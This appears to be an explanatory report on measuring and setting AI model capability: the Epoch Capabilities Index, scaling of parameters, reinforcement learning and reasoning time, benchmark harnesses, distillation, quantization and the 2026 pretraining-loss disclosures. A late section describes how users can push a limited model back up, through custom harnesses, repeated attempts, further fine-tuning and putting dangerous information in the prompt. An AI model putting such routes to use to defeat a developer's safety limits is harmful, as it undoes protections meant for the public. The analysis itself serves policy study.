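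To build its index, Epoch AI estimates every model's capability and every benchmark's difficulty and slope together. This allows it to compare two models scored on different benchmarks, as long as enough other models' scores link those benchmarks. The index draws on 41 benchmarks, and a model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to get a value. Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and every other value is relative to those two. The calculation doesn't use dates, sizes or compute, so the index can include models whose developers disclose none of them.

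*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025), the paper behind the index, acknowledges that one number can't describe everything a model does. Claude models did better on software engineering than their overall level predicted, and worse on a test that used images. Newer models are also uneven. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) gives OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra an ECI of 166 overall, 170 for mathematics and 164 for software engineering. Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower overall, at 164, but higher in software engineering, at 167. A developer aiming for an ECI of 165 could end up with either profile.

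Meta's model families give a rough idea of how finely a developer could aim on this scale, because Meta trained the different sizes in each family on about the same amount of text. In Epoch AI's table of scores, the Llama 2 models gained 15 points between 7 billion and 70 billion parameters. The Llama 3.1 models gained 14 points between 8 billion and 405 billion, or about 8 for each tenfold increase in parameters. Scores are approximate even for finished, thoroughly tested models. Claude Fable 5, for example, has an ECI of 162, with a 90% range from 159 to 166. If the Llama slopes still applied at that level, which nobody has shown, the width of that range would match a three- to sixfold difference in training compute.

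### A faster frontier since 2024

Among released models that don't produce a long chain of reasoning before they answer, the highest ECI rose by about 6 points a year from GPT-4 in March 2023 to GPT-4.5 in February 2025. Starting with o1-mini, one of OpenAI's first reasoning models, in September 2024, the highest ECI rose by about 14 points a year. Epoch AI calculated both rates from data as of September 1, 2026.

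The newest score is higher still. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 174, as Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported on November 11. The 14-point trend pointed to about 168 for that week, with a 90% range of 164 to 174, so the new model is at the very top of what the trend allows. One model isn't enough to establish another acceleration. (Anthropic also keeps an internal version of the index, the AECI.)

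The link with reasoning models is plausible but less certain than the two rates suggest, because Epoch AI sorted the models into two groups before fitting the lines. An earlier Epoch AI analysis estimated the date of the change from the data as April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models came out. The acceleration may also be narrower than "general capability" suggests. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (Epoch AI, 2026) found it in three of four measures, all concentrated in mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers. The fourth, based on WeirdML, showed no change of pace.

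The frontier's rate of progress matters a lot to a developer who defines a target relative to it. Staying one year behind meant a gap of 6 ECI points on the old trend and means a gap of 14 on the new one.

### Compute, date and recipe rise together

Newer models usually have more compute, better algorithms and better data, all at once. A plot of scores against compute across developers therefore gives compute some of the credit for the rest. Ho and colleagues tried to separate them by looking within single families, where the recipe stays fixed:

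capability = k × ln(compute) + b

The paper estimates k, the benefit of extra compute, from three generations of Llama. It uses b to measure how good a model's recipe is, and finds that b rose by about 0.30 a year among frontier models, on the paper's original scale. With an average k of 0.168, the compute needed for a given capability falls by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about 6, each year.

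That estimate is shaky. The annual reduction could be anywhere from none to fiftyfold, depending on the Llama generation used for k. The method also assumes that better recipes help small and large training runs equally, which Ho and colleagues didn't have enough data to test.

Benchmark scores may also overstate what some models can do, because questions can leak into training data and developers can train specifically for a popular test. Epoch AI sees some evidence that developers of open models do more of this, and studies of size and compute depend heavily on open models. The Harvard and Stanford team looked for leaks by comparing scores on AIME 2025, a mathematics competition, with scores on an older test, MATH-500. If AIME questions had leaked, models released after the competition should do better on it than their MATH-500 scores predict. They did slightly better, but the difference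 was small enough to be chance (p = 0.15, with 90 models). This comparison couldn't detect inflation that affected both benchmarks.

### The same score from fewer parameters

Better recipes also change what a given parameter count means. These are dense open models of about 30 billion parameters, with their scores from Epoch AI:

| Model | Released | Parameters | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-33B | February 2023 | 33 billion | 107 |
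| Yi-34B | November 2023 | 34 billion | 117 |
| Gemma 2 27B | June 2024 | 27 billion | 122 |
| Gemma 3 27B | March 2025 | 27 billion | 131 |
| Gemma 4 31B | April 2026 | 31 billion | 142 |

In *Densing Law of LLMs* (2024), Xiao, Cai and colleagues measure the rate of this trend. They define a model's density as the number of parameters a reference model would need to match its scores, divided by its actual parameter count. The highest density among open models doubled about every three months. At that rate, reaching a given score takes a sixteenth as many parameters after a year.

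The ECI figures allow a rough check of the published rate. Models of about 30 billion parameters gained around 11.5 points a year. If a tenfold increase in parameters adds 15 points, as in Llama 2, a year of progress was equivalent to about a sixfold increase in parameters. If it adds 8, as in Llama 3.1, the equivalent increase is about 27-fold. The number of parameters needed for a given score then halves every two and a half to five months, so the published rate is believable but far from exact.

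There are good reasons not to treat the fall in parameters as a law. Much of it came from over-training. Llama 3-8B scored 116 in April 2024, slightly above the 114 of Llama 2-70B nine months earlier, with about a ninth of the parameters. But training it took about 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP, compared with about 8.4 × 10²³ for Llama 2-70B, so Meta saved very little training compute. Some small models also benefit from compute that their own training runs don't include. For this reason, Ho and colleagues leave out distilled models, which learn from a larger model's outputs. They point out that large amounts of synthetic training data raise the same problem.

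The choice of models can make the number of parameters needed for a given score appear to fall almost arbitrarily fast. Five days after Meta released Llama 3-70B, which scores 123, Microsoft released the 7.4-billion-parameter phi-3-small, which scores 122. A trend based on these two models alone would show an implausible tenfold drop in less than a week.

The rate also depends heavily on the task. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* estimates the attainable score for a 13-billion-parameter model at the beginning and end of the period its data covers. The score rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5, but only from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro, where larger models kept a clear lead. Small models can evidently learn to do mathematics very well, but they still have trouble storing as much knowledge as large ones.

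A parameter count fixed today will therefore correspond to a different level of performance next year. Suppose a developer had decided in early 2023 never to release a model above 33 billion parameters, because LLaMA-33B, with an ECI of 107, seemed safely weak. By April 2026 that rule would have allowed a model with an ECI of 142, well above the original GPT-4 at 126 and about level with o1, OpenAI's best model at the end of 2024. The developer could lower the limit every year to hold performance steady, but would have to choose how fast. After two years, a limit reduced sixfold annually would be about 20 times higher than one reduced 27-fold annually, and a rate that held mathematics performance steady would be much too strict for knowledge.

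## Changing performance without changing size: reinforcement learning, thinking time and compression

A developer fixes a model's parameter count when training starts but can change its performance long afterwards. More reinforcement learning usually raises scores, as does letting the model reason for longer before it answers. The developer can also shrink a finished model or try to weaken a single ability. Some of these methods give much finer control than parameter count does, but users can also apply some of them to push a released model above the level its developer chose.

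### Reinforcement learning follows an S-curve

In reinforcement learning for reasoning, the model writes several answers to each problem, a program checks them, and training makes the model more likely to write answers like the correct ones. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by one AI chip) measuring how performance rises with this training. They fitted the curve

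R = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid / C)^B)

Here C is the compute spent on reinforcement learning alone, and R is the pass rate, the share of attempts at held-out problems that succeed. R₀ is the starting pass rate and A is the ceiling. C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half of its total gain, and B sets how steep the curve is.

The largest run trained a model with 8 billion parameters on mathematics. A curve fitted to the first 50,000 GPU-hours closely predicted the pass rate up to 100,000. For Llama 4 Scout, a larger mixture of experts, a fit to the first 16,000 GPU-hours stayed accurate up to 45,000. These forecasts extend to two to three times the compute used for the fit, compared with 300 times for Marin's forecast of pretraining loss, and they extrapolate from the early part of the same run rather than from smaller models.

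Stopping training at a chosen level of performance is easier than forecasting that level. Khatri and colleagues measured the pass rate every 100 steps, using 16 answers to each of 1,000 problems. Their largest run lasted 7,400 steps, so even a rise from 0 to 100% would have averaged only 1.4 points between measurements.

To plan the compute in advance, a developer can solve the formula for C:

C = C_mid × ((R − R₀) / (A − R))^(1/B)

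The ceiling poses the same problem here as the loss floor does in pretraining. In three repeated runs of the team's best recipe, the fitted ceiling varied by about 2 points either way. The table uses B = 2, an assumed starting pass rate of 25%, and a ceiling of 61%, which that recipe reached in one comparison. The entries are multiples of C_mid.

| Target pass rate | Ceiling 59% | Ceiling 61% | Ceiling 63% |
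|---|---|---|---|
| 43% | 1.06 | 1.00 | 0.95 |
| 52% | 1.96 | 1.73 | 1.57 |
| 58% | 5.7 | 3.3 | 2.6 |
| 60% | Unreachable | 5.9 | 3.4 |

Uncertainty about the ceiling has little effect on the compute needed in the middle of the curve, but at 58% the effect is more than a factor of two.

The ceiling also depends on details of the recipe. Calculating the model's last layer at higher numerical precision raised the ceiling from 52% to 61%. Larger batches of problems raised it too, although small batches looked better early on. Khatri and colleagues found that runs with small batches stopped improving on other benchmarks while their pass rate on the held-out problems was still rising. The held-out problems came from the same collection as the training problems, so a developer who reaches a target pass rate on them could still fall short on other benchmarks.

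In *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026), Cheng, Huang and colleagues tested forecasts on a wider set of tasks. They trained Qwen3-14B on mathematics in one run and on mathematics with some programming in another, fitted curves to the first 200 steps, and then continued training to step 350, nearly twice the compute. They compared the S-curve with a model in which performance follows a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of compute. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) reports this straight-line pattern for that model's accuracy on its training problems.

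Over the first 200 steps, the two curves were often almost identical, so a developer at step 200 had no good way of knowing which curve to trust. After that, the model trained only on mathematics stayed closer to the straight line, while the other model levelled off as the S-curve predicted. Both forecasts were reliable for mathematics and for the average of all the benchmarks, but much less so for programming and planning.

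### What pretraining contributes

How much a model gains from reinforcement learning depends on its pretraining. Shen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training*, studied this with chess, because small models can learn to play and a program can check every move. They pretrained models of 5 million to 1 billion parameters on human games, fine-tuned them on written-out lines of play, then used reinforcement learning on chess puzzles. From 36 combinations of pretraining and reinforcement learning, they derived

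score = f(L) + g × (log₁₀ C − log₁₀ C_ref)

where L is the pretraining loss, C is the reinforcement-learning compute and C_ref is a fixed reference amount. The function f converts the loss into a score at that reference amount. The slope g is the gain from each tenfold increase in C, and it rises mainly with the number of pretraining tokens.

The models ranked in almost the same order by pretraining loss as by their scores after reinforcement learning. The rank correlation rose from 0.93 with little reinforcement learning to 0.99 with a lot. A language model with 1 billion parameters, trained mostly on mathematical text, showed the same pattern. So pretraining loss can still help predict how the finished model will perform, provided that every model gets the same post-training.

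Under the law, a developer can also reach the same score in several ways. For the chess model with 20 million parameters, the best share of compute for reinforcement learning rose from 5% to 32% as total compute grew. A weakly pretrained model gained too little from the extra training to catch up.

### Side effects on other abilities

Reinforcement learning on one subject also changes performance on others, in directions that are hard to predict. When Cheng and colleagues trained a Qwen and a Gemma model on the same mathematics problems, both improved at mathematics, but on many other tasks one got better and the other got worse.

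They suggest that the training changes which strategies a model prefers. Across 16 answers to the same question, Qwen used an average of 3.24 different strategies before the training and 2.66 after. If another task needs a strategy that the training has made rare, performance on that task falls. But about 13% of the trained model's answers used a strategy that had not appeared in the original model's 16 answers, so some rare strategies became more common.

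This can raise a model's score on one attempt and lower its score on many. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in N independent attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose a test has two problems. Before training, the model solves the first 30% of the time and the second 0.5% of the time. After training, it solves the first 80% of the time and the second 0.01% of the time. Its average score with one attempt at each problem rises from 15% to 40%. With 1,024 attempts at each problem, its average score falls from nearly 100% to about 55%, because it has almost lost the ability to solve the second one.

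Cheng and colleagues often saw this pattern in mathematics. But on BoxNet, a planning task that the original Qwen model rarely solved, scores rose from 3.8% to 9.9% on one attempt and from 34% to 51% on 1,024. A developer therefore can't assume that the model that scores lower on one attempt will also score lower on a thousand.

Oxford AIGI's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) gives a reason to expect narrow gains from reinforcement learning. Late in pretraining, a model can learn about 3 bits of new information from each token. In reinforcement learning, it may write 10,000 tokens, or a million on a long task, before it receives a single bit indicating whether it succeeded. The essay hypothesizes that models will improve greatly on the tasks they practise and much less on everything else. The mixed results outside mathematics are consistent with this, but far from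 proof. If the hypothesis is right, developers can use reinforcement learning to set particular abilities, but it is a poor way to set a model's general level of performance.

### Thinking time as a dial

A model trained in this way learns to use long chains of thought, so a developer can also adjust performance after training by changing how long the model reasons. Many models have a reasoning-effort setting with levels such as "low", "medium" and "high", and they typically write more reasoning before answering at higher levels.

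Developers can control the length of reasoning during training or use. Meta trained Muse Spark with a reward for correct answers minus a penalty for thinking time. On some tests the model first improved by thinking longer, then learned to solve the problems with far fewer tokens, and then lengthened its reasoning again and improved further. The same number of tokens therefore produced different levels of performance at different stages of training. Khatri and colleagues used a more direct method, cutting the reasoning off at a limit by inserting a notice that time is up and a request for the answer. A developer could set such a limit to any number of tokens.

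On several benchmarks, using about 100 times as much compute at the time of use raises a model's score from roughly 20% to 80%. OpenAI's launch chart for o1 showed this on the AIME mathematics competition, and Anthropic's first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, behaved similarly. Increasing o1's reinforcement-learning compute by the same factor raised its score only from about 33% to 66%. If the rise from 20% to 80% follows an S-curve in the logarithm of compute, doubling the thinking time of a model that scores 50% adds about 10 points, and increasing it by 10% adds about 1.4. This is fine control compared with pretraining, and developers can easily reverse the change.

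The pattern has many exceptions. Some models stop improving well below 80%, and others improve at a different rate. According to ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard*, scores typically flatten as reasoning time increases.

Many tasks have no right answer, so researchers need another way to measure what extra computation buys. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) uses Elo ratings, in which a difference of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Suppose one agent makes N independent attempts and keeps the best, while another makes a single attempt of the same kind. The best of all N + 1 attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first agent wins with odds of N to 1. Its advantage is

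400 × log₁₀ N

Each tenfold increase in compute therefore adds exactly 400 points on any task. If an agent gains less than 400 points by working ten times as long, using the best of ten fresh attempts would have been better. This assumes that someone can tell which attempt is best, which is easy for a program with good tests and much harder for an essay.

### One model, two official scores

The software around a model can matter more than its thinking time. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *Results* reports that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on it. On the benchmark's standard set-up, the model scored 70.3%, according to an ARC Prize figure quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*.

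The difference comes from the harness, the program that shows the model each game and carries out its moves. The standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. The adapted one also keeps its hidden reasoning from one move to the next and condenses long histories. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* gives a full breakdown for the model's predecessor:

| Reasoning effort | Standard score | Standard cost | Adapted score | Adapted cost |
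|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | $37,317 | 98.4% | $18,147 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

With the standard harness, the score varies by 45 points across effort settings, but it doesn't rise steadily with effort. "Low" does much worse than no reasoning, and no setting gives a score between 39% and 54%. With the adapted harness, the setting hardly affects the score. Higher effort also made most runs cheaper, perhaps because a model that reasons more about each move needs fewer moves. A developer therefore has to test every setting, because a lower one may not make the model weaker or cheaper.

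OpenAI had already shown the effect on a weaker model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 7.8% in the official test and 38.3% when OpenAI switched on the same two features, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. In *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*, OpenAI acknowledges that a generic harness makes models easier to compare fairly, but points out that commercial developers tune the harness to each model. François Chollet, a co-founder of ARC Prize, accepted general-purpose settings that any customer can use, but rejected harnesses made for the benchmark. ARC Prize now publishes both scores. The adapted score is the one that matters for a limit on capability, because it is the better guide to what a customer can get from the model.

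Like an effort setting, a spending limit does not fix the performance developers can get for long. According to OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, GPT-6.2 Astra beat GPT-6 Astra by 5.2 points on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. ARC Prize's list dates the two models less than three months apart.

### Making a smaller model from a larger one

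A developer that has already trained a large model can use it to make weaker ones. In distillation, a small "student" model learns to match the probabilities that a large "teacher" gives to every possible next token. These probabilities provide more information than the one token that actually came next. In *Distillation Scaling Laws* (2025), Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues at Apple trained models of 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters and fitted a law that predicts the student's loss from its size, its training tokens and the teacher's loss. The student's loss usually falls as the teacher improves, but a teacher that is too strong for its student can make the student worse.

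With such a law, a developer can aim for a chosen loss much as it would in ordinary pretraining. If the teacher already exists, distillation takes less compute than ordinary pretraining, up to an amount of compute that grows with the student's size. If the developer would have to train a teacher just for this, ordinary pretraining is usually better. Distillation still requires a new training run for each performance level the developer wants.

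Quantization needs little or no further training. It stores each parameter with fewer bits, so the parameter count stays the same but the model takes up less memory. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters would fill 5.6 terabytes at 16 bits each and 1.4 terabytes at 4 bits. Kumar, Ankner and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Precision*, fitted the loss that this adds to a finished model:

added loss = K × (D^a / N^b) × e^(−P/c)

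N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training tokens, P is the number of bits kept, and the other letters are positive constants. Removing bits therefore does little harm at first but a great deal later, and it does more harm to small, over-trained models. Quantization is useful for saving memory, but it is a crude way to set performance because it has few steps and most of the change comes in the last ones.

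The nearest thing to a literal size dial is a nested model, which contains smaller working models inside it. Devvrit, Kudugunta and colleagues (2023) introduced one design in *MatFormer*. Each layer of a language model has a wide block of units that processes every token. MatFormer trains the block so that the first half of its units, or the first quarter, also works without the rest. A developer can then cut the model down as follows:

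1. Choose a width for each layer, which need not be the same throughout.
2. Delete the units beyond that width.
3. Test the smaller model, and adjust the widths if it is too strong or too weak.

Models as small as 582 million parameters, cut from a single model with 850 million, did better than models of the same sizes trained separately. If each of 30 layers can have either of two widths, a developer can choose among 31 sizes and about a billion arrangements, although it would have to test any arrangement it meant to release.

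Google used this design in Gemma 3n, an open model for phones and laptops. The larger version, E4B, contains the smaller one, E2B, and developers can extract models of sizes between the two. The names refer to effective sizes of about 4 billion and 2 billion parameters, which reflect the memory the models need.

Nested models therefore give developers fine control over performance, but only within a narrow range. Halving the parameters would lower a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index by about 2 to 5 points, at the rates seen in Meta's Llama families. Frontier models have recently gained that much in two to four months. A nested model could help a developer choose between neighbouring levels of performance, but it couldn't turn a frontier model into one that is safely weak.

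### Lowering one ability and keeping the rest

Shrinking a model weakens most of its abilities. A developer worried about one kind of misuse would prefer to remove only the dangerous ability, and can try to do this by leaving the relevant text out of pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) filtered out documents related to biological weapons and trained models of 6.9 billion parameters on the rest. These models knew much less about the subject, and the team found no loss of unrelated abilities.

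This is good evidence that a developer can reduce one kind of knowledge without reducing general performance. Filtering works best when an ability depends on facts from a small, recognisable set of documents. It would probably be much less effective against an ability such as finding flaws in software, which draws on ordinary programming skill. It is also better suited to keeping an ability very low than to setting it at a chosen intermediate level, because the developer sees the effect only after pretraining.

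Meta has used filtering on a commercial model, Muse Spark. It credits the model's refusals in biology and chemistry to filtered pretraining data, safety training and safeguards around the model. But a model can refuse requests it is able to answer, and Meta doesn't separate the effect of the filtering from that of the other two measures in its announcement.

### Whether a lowered level holds

With any of these choices, someone else may be able to raise the model's performance again, often without access to its parameters. Strands Agents, a project that makes software for building AI agents, connected its own harness to Claude Opus 5, which had an official ARC-AGI-3 score of 30.16%. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that the model then completed every level. The two scores may not come from the same games, because ARC Prize keeps its official test set semi-private.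 But even if the true gain was much smaller, a developer that had released the model because it scored 30% would have misjudged what customers could do with it.

Users can also get around a limit by trying repeatedly. If a model succeeds 10% of the time and its attempts are independent, 22 attempts give a 90% chance of at least one success. A developer that runs the model on its own computers can cap reasoning effort and watch for suspicious use, but it can't easily stop customers from asking again and checking the answers themselves. The cap works better on tasks where answers are hard to check or a failed attempt has serious consequences.

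A developer that publishes the weights gives up even these controls and can't take the model back. A low score is especially easy for others to raise if it comes only from limited post-training, because they can do more post-training at a small fraction of the cost of pretraining.

Filtered knowledge is harder to restore, but the protection has limits. O'Brien and colleagues found that their models withstood up to 10,000 steps of further training on 300 million tokens of text about biological threats, over ten times as much as earlier methods. For a model of that size, this training takes about 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-thousandth of the compute that Marin used for its largest Delphi model. The filtered models could still use dangerous information when someone put it in the prompt, so a user with the right documents and a search tool could get round the filter without any training.

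## The loss curves OpenAI and Anthropic published in 2026

Post-training and longer reasoning can greatly raise a model's benchmark scores without changing its pretraining loss. For years outsiders could see only the leading models' scores, because developers kept the losses secret. OpenAI published its losses on November 22, 2026, and Anthropic followed on December 4. The companies were arguing over whether the industry should use loss to limit AI development, but their figures are also the best public evidence of how closely loss tracks ability in the strongest models.

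### What each company measured

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the log-perplexity of the company's pretrained models from GPT-3.5 onwards. The test text comes from OpenAI's internal codebase, and Hindustan Times' *OpenAI reveals internal pretraining metrics, wants an AI speed limit* describes it as a fixed snapshot that the company keeps out of training. Pachocki chose this measurement because OpenAI now relies on it most to judge its pretraining, but he acknowledged that code would be a poor test of GPT-2 and GPT-3, given their training data.

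Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer and first author on the 2020 scaling-law study, replied in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) by publishing the losses of the Claude models. He called loss an excellent research tool, useful for forecasting how strong a model will be after pretraining. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 (Synced) lists the individual values in *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026).

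| | OpenAI | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| First model in the series | GPT-3.5: 0.99 | Claude 1: 0.313 |
| Latest released model | GPT-6.2 Astra: 0.761 | Claude Fable 5.2: 0.237 |
| Internal model, November 2026 | 0.732 | 0.225 |
| Fall from first to latest released | 23% | 24% |

Fable 5.2's loss is less than a third of GPT-6.2 Astra's, but that doesn't show that it predicts text better. Faisal (2026) notes in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that only the shapes of the two curves are comparable, because each company uses its own data and units. A change of units alone can produce a gap this large. If a token averages four bytes, a loss of 0.761 nats per token equals 0.761 / (4 × 0.693) = 0.27 bits per byte. Percentages remove the difference in units but not the difference in text, so the close match between 23% and 24% may be a coincidence.

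Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, reported a log-perplexity of 0.819 for its MAI-2 Base model, in a statement quoted by Zvi Mowshowitz. The figure is directly comparable with OpenAI's because Microsoft used OpenAI's test text, with permission, and its model has the same tokeniser. Suleyman put the result in the same range as that of the pretrained model behind GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's models could still have an advantage if OpenAI trains them on other parts of its codebase. Suleyman calls the arrangement a special case and expects most comparisons between companies to need bits per byte and different test sets.

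### Abilities along OpenAI's curve

Pachocki matches several levels of loss with the abilities that OpenAI saw there:

| Log-perplexity | Perplexity | What OpenAI reports or expects |
|---|---|---|
| About 0.99 (GPT-3.5) | 2.7 | Fluent conversation |
| About 0.91 (GPT-4) | 2.5 | Productive use of chain-of-thought reasoning |
| Below 0.8 | Below 2.2 | Transformative abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics |
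| About 0.76 | 2.1 | Groundbreaking results on open mathematics problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | Further transformative abilities, of an unknown kind |

All the progress from the first ChatGPT to a model that solves open problems in mathematics therefore corresponds to a fall in perplexity from 2.7 to 2.1. OpenAI had been giving its models such problems for more than a year before a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to solve them.

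Losses were matched to abilities only afterwards. Pachocki says it was not at all clear in advance that these abilities would appear at these levels. Mowshowitz quotes the AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky as saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. The expectation for 0.68 to 0.70 is an extrapolation from recent progress, and Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities will be or whether OpenAI is testing for them today. A developer could reach a target loss of 0.69 and still have to test the finished model to learn what it can do.

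Equal falls in loss may not bring equal gains in ability either. Pachocki expects small falls in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as models approach the floor, but OpenAI doesn't know where the floor is. The fall from GPT-4's 0.91 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 can show how much the floor's location matters, using the exponent of −0.18 that links compute to reducible loss in the refitted Chinchilla law. That exponent comes from different text, so the results are only illustrative.

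| Assumed floor | Increase in compute that would give the same fall |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.7 times |
| 0.5 | 12 times |
| 0.6 | 38 times |
| 0.7 | About 960 times |

The same two measurements could represent a modest improvement or an enormous one.

### Equal losses, unequal scores

Kaplan set the losses beside scores on the AECI, Anthropic's internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index. Among models from 2024 and early 2025, the two measures often disagree:

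| Model | Pretraining loss (each company's own scale) | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0.279 | 130 |
| Claude 3.6 Sonnet | 0.279 | 132.9 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.279 | 140.5 |
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The Sonnet models gained 10.5 points with no visible change in loss. OpenAI's models gained 22 points between GPT-4o and o3, while loss fell by 0.002. The frontier has advanced about 14 points a year since reasoning models arrived, so a 22-point gain represents more than a year and a half of progress. GPT-4.5 predicts code better than o3 but scores 12 points lower.

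The gap between o1 and o3 in Anthropic's index also appears in Epoch AI's public version, where o1 scores 142.7 and o3 scores 147.1. Their 90% ranges don't overlap.

These series are close to natural experiments because the pretrained model barely changed while the companies changed what they did to it afterwards. Most of the gain must therefore have come from post-training and from reasoning at the time of use. Kaplan attributes most of it to large-scale reinforcement learning.

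The loss can still be informative. GPT-4o and GPT-4.5 both answer without a long chain of reasoning, so comparing them is fairer than comparing GPT-4.5 with o3. GPT-4.5's loss is 0.028 lower than GPT-4o's, and its score is 10 points higher. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 nine months later, so better post-training may account for some of those points, but a scaling law would predict that the model with the lower loss scores higher.

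Faisal quotes Kaplan's summary that loss tends to give "a lower bound on model capabilities but not an upper bound". A developer that reaches a low loss can expect at least a certain level of ability after competent post-training, and can then go well beyond it. Choosing a loss is therefore more useful for ensuring that a model is strong enough than for keeping it from being too strong.

Loss may be a better guide to what a model can do when it doesn't write out its reasoning than when it does. According to Synced, Kaplan acknowledges OpenAI's finding that models complete more tasks without a chain of thought as their loss falls. This fits the table, where most of the models that score far higher than expected from their loss reason at length.

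### The link among recent Claude models

Loss and ability agree much better among Anthropic's models since June 2026. Synced gives both figures for these seven:

| Model | Loss | AECI |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | 0.250 | 169.9 |
| Fable 5.1 | 0.248 | 174.6 |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.243 | 177.4 |
| Internal model, August | 0.238 | 175.8 |
| Fable 5.2 | 0.237 | 179.4 |
| Internal model, September | 0.231 | 181.8 |
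| Internal model, November | 0.225 | 186.3 |

The last of these is the strongest model that Anthropic uses internally. Models with a lower loss score higher, except that the internal model from August has both a lower loss and a lower score than Opus 5.5. A straight line fitted to the seven models rises about 5.6 AECI points for each 0.01 fall in loss and comes within 2.6 points of every model's score. An error of 2.6 points is about two months of progress at the frontier's recent pace, which would be accurate enough for many purposes.

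The line does not fit models outside this group. At a loss of 0.279 it gives an AECI of about 155, but the three Sonnet models with that loss scored between 130 and 140.5. A developer with this line in 2024 would have overestimated its model's score by 15 to 25 points. Post-training and reasoning have since improved so much that the same loss now goes with a much higher score, and there is no reason to think the line will stay where it is.

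Even within the group, the apparent precision depends on the index. Fable 5.2's loss is 0.011 lower than Fable 5.1's, and it scores 4.8 points higher on the AECI but 10 points higher on the public index. GPT-6.2 Astra has an AECI of 176.4, 3 points below Fable 5.2, but the comparison is complicated because Anthropic tested its own models in their best internal configuration and OpenAI's in their public one.

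### A sharp bend in OpenAI's curve

OpenAI's loss fell very little for years and then fell quickly. Mowshowitz points out that GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, almost three years apart, differ little in pretraining, so nearly all of OpenAI's progress in that period came from post-training and the shift to reasoning models. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, written for METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, Cotra and Denain (2026) fitted two straight lines to OpenAI's loss figures against release dates, leaving out its unreleased internal model. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year up to February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, 7.1 times as fast.

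Synced reports the acceleration in METR's analysis as roughly 4 to 10 times, and adds that the Epoch Capabilities Index did not speed up by nearly as much. At OpenAI, scores climbed quickly while loss was almost flat, and when loss began to fall quickly, scores did not accelerate to match. This may be because developers need time to learn how to post-train a stronger base model, or because a given fall in loss raises the index by less than the bend in the loss curve suggests.

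Any forecast depends heavily on the choice of trend. Starting from the internal model's 0.732, OpenAI would reach 0.70 in about two and a half months and 0.68 in four months at the new rate. At the old rate, it would reach 0.70 in about a year and a half and 0.68 in more than two years.

Anthropic's curve bends less than OpenAI's. From Claude 1 in March 2023 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, its loss fell by about 0.018 a year. From Mythos Preview, which had a loss of 0.250 in April 2026, to the internal model of November, it fell by about 0.04 a year, a little over twice as fast. This comparison overstates the recent pace because it runs from a release date to an internal date, and a model exists for some time before its developer releases it.

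The philosopher Toby Ord worries that the shape of OpenAI's graph is a measurement artefact. Mowshowitz thinks this is unlikely but possible, and notes that OpenAI admits it has only a small amount of held-out text. A small test set is less of a problem for comparing models than for measuring a single model's score, because every model predicts the same text and much of the random error cancels out. But a small set is more likely to be unrepresentative.

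Mowshowitz also mentions a concern that OpenAI may not have corrected for the change from the tokeniser used by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 to the newer one used by GPT-4o. If the newer tokeniser fits 5% more text into each token, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a loss per token about 5% higher, enough to raise it from 0.86 to 0.90. This could have hidden some progress between GPT-4 and GPT-4o and made the later bend look sharper than it was. It can't explain the fall from o3's 0.902 to GPT-6.2 Astra's 0.761 unless OpenAI changed tokenisers again.

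### Strong models from less compute than outsiders assumed

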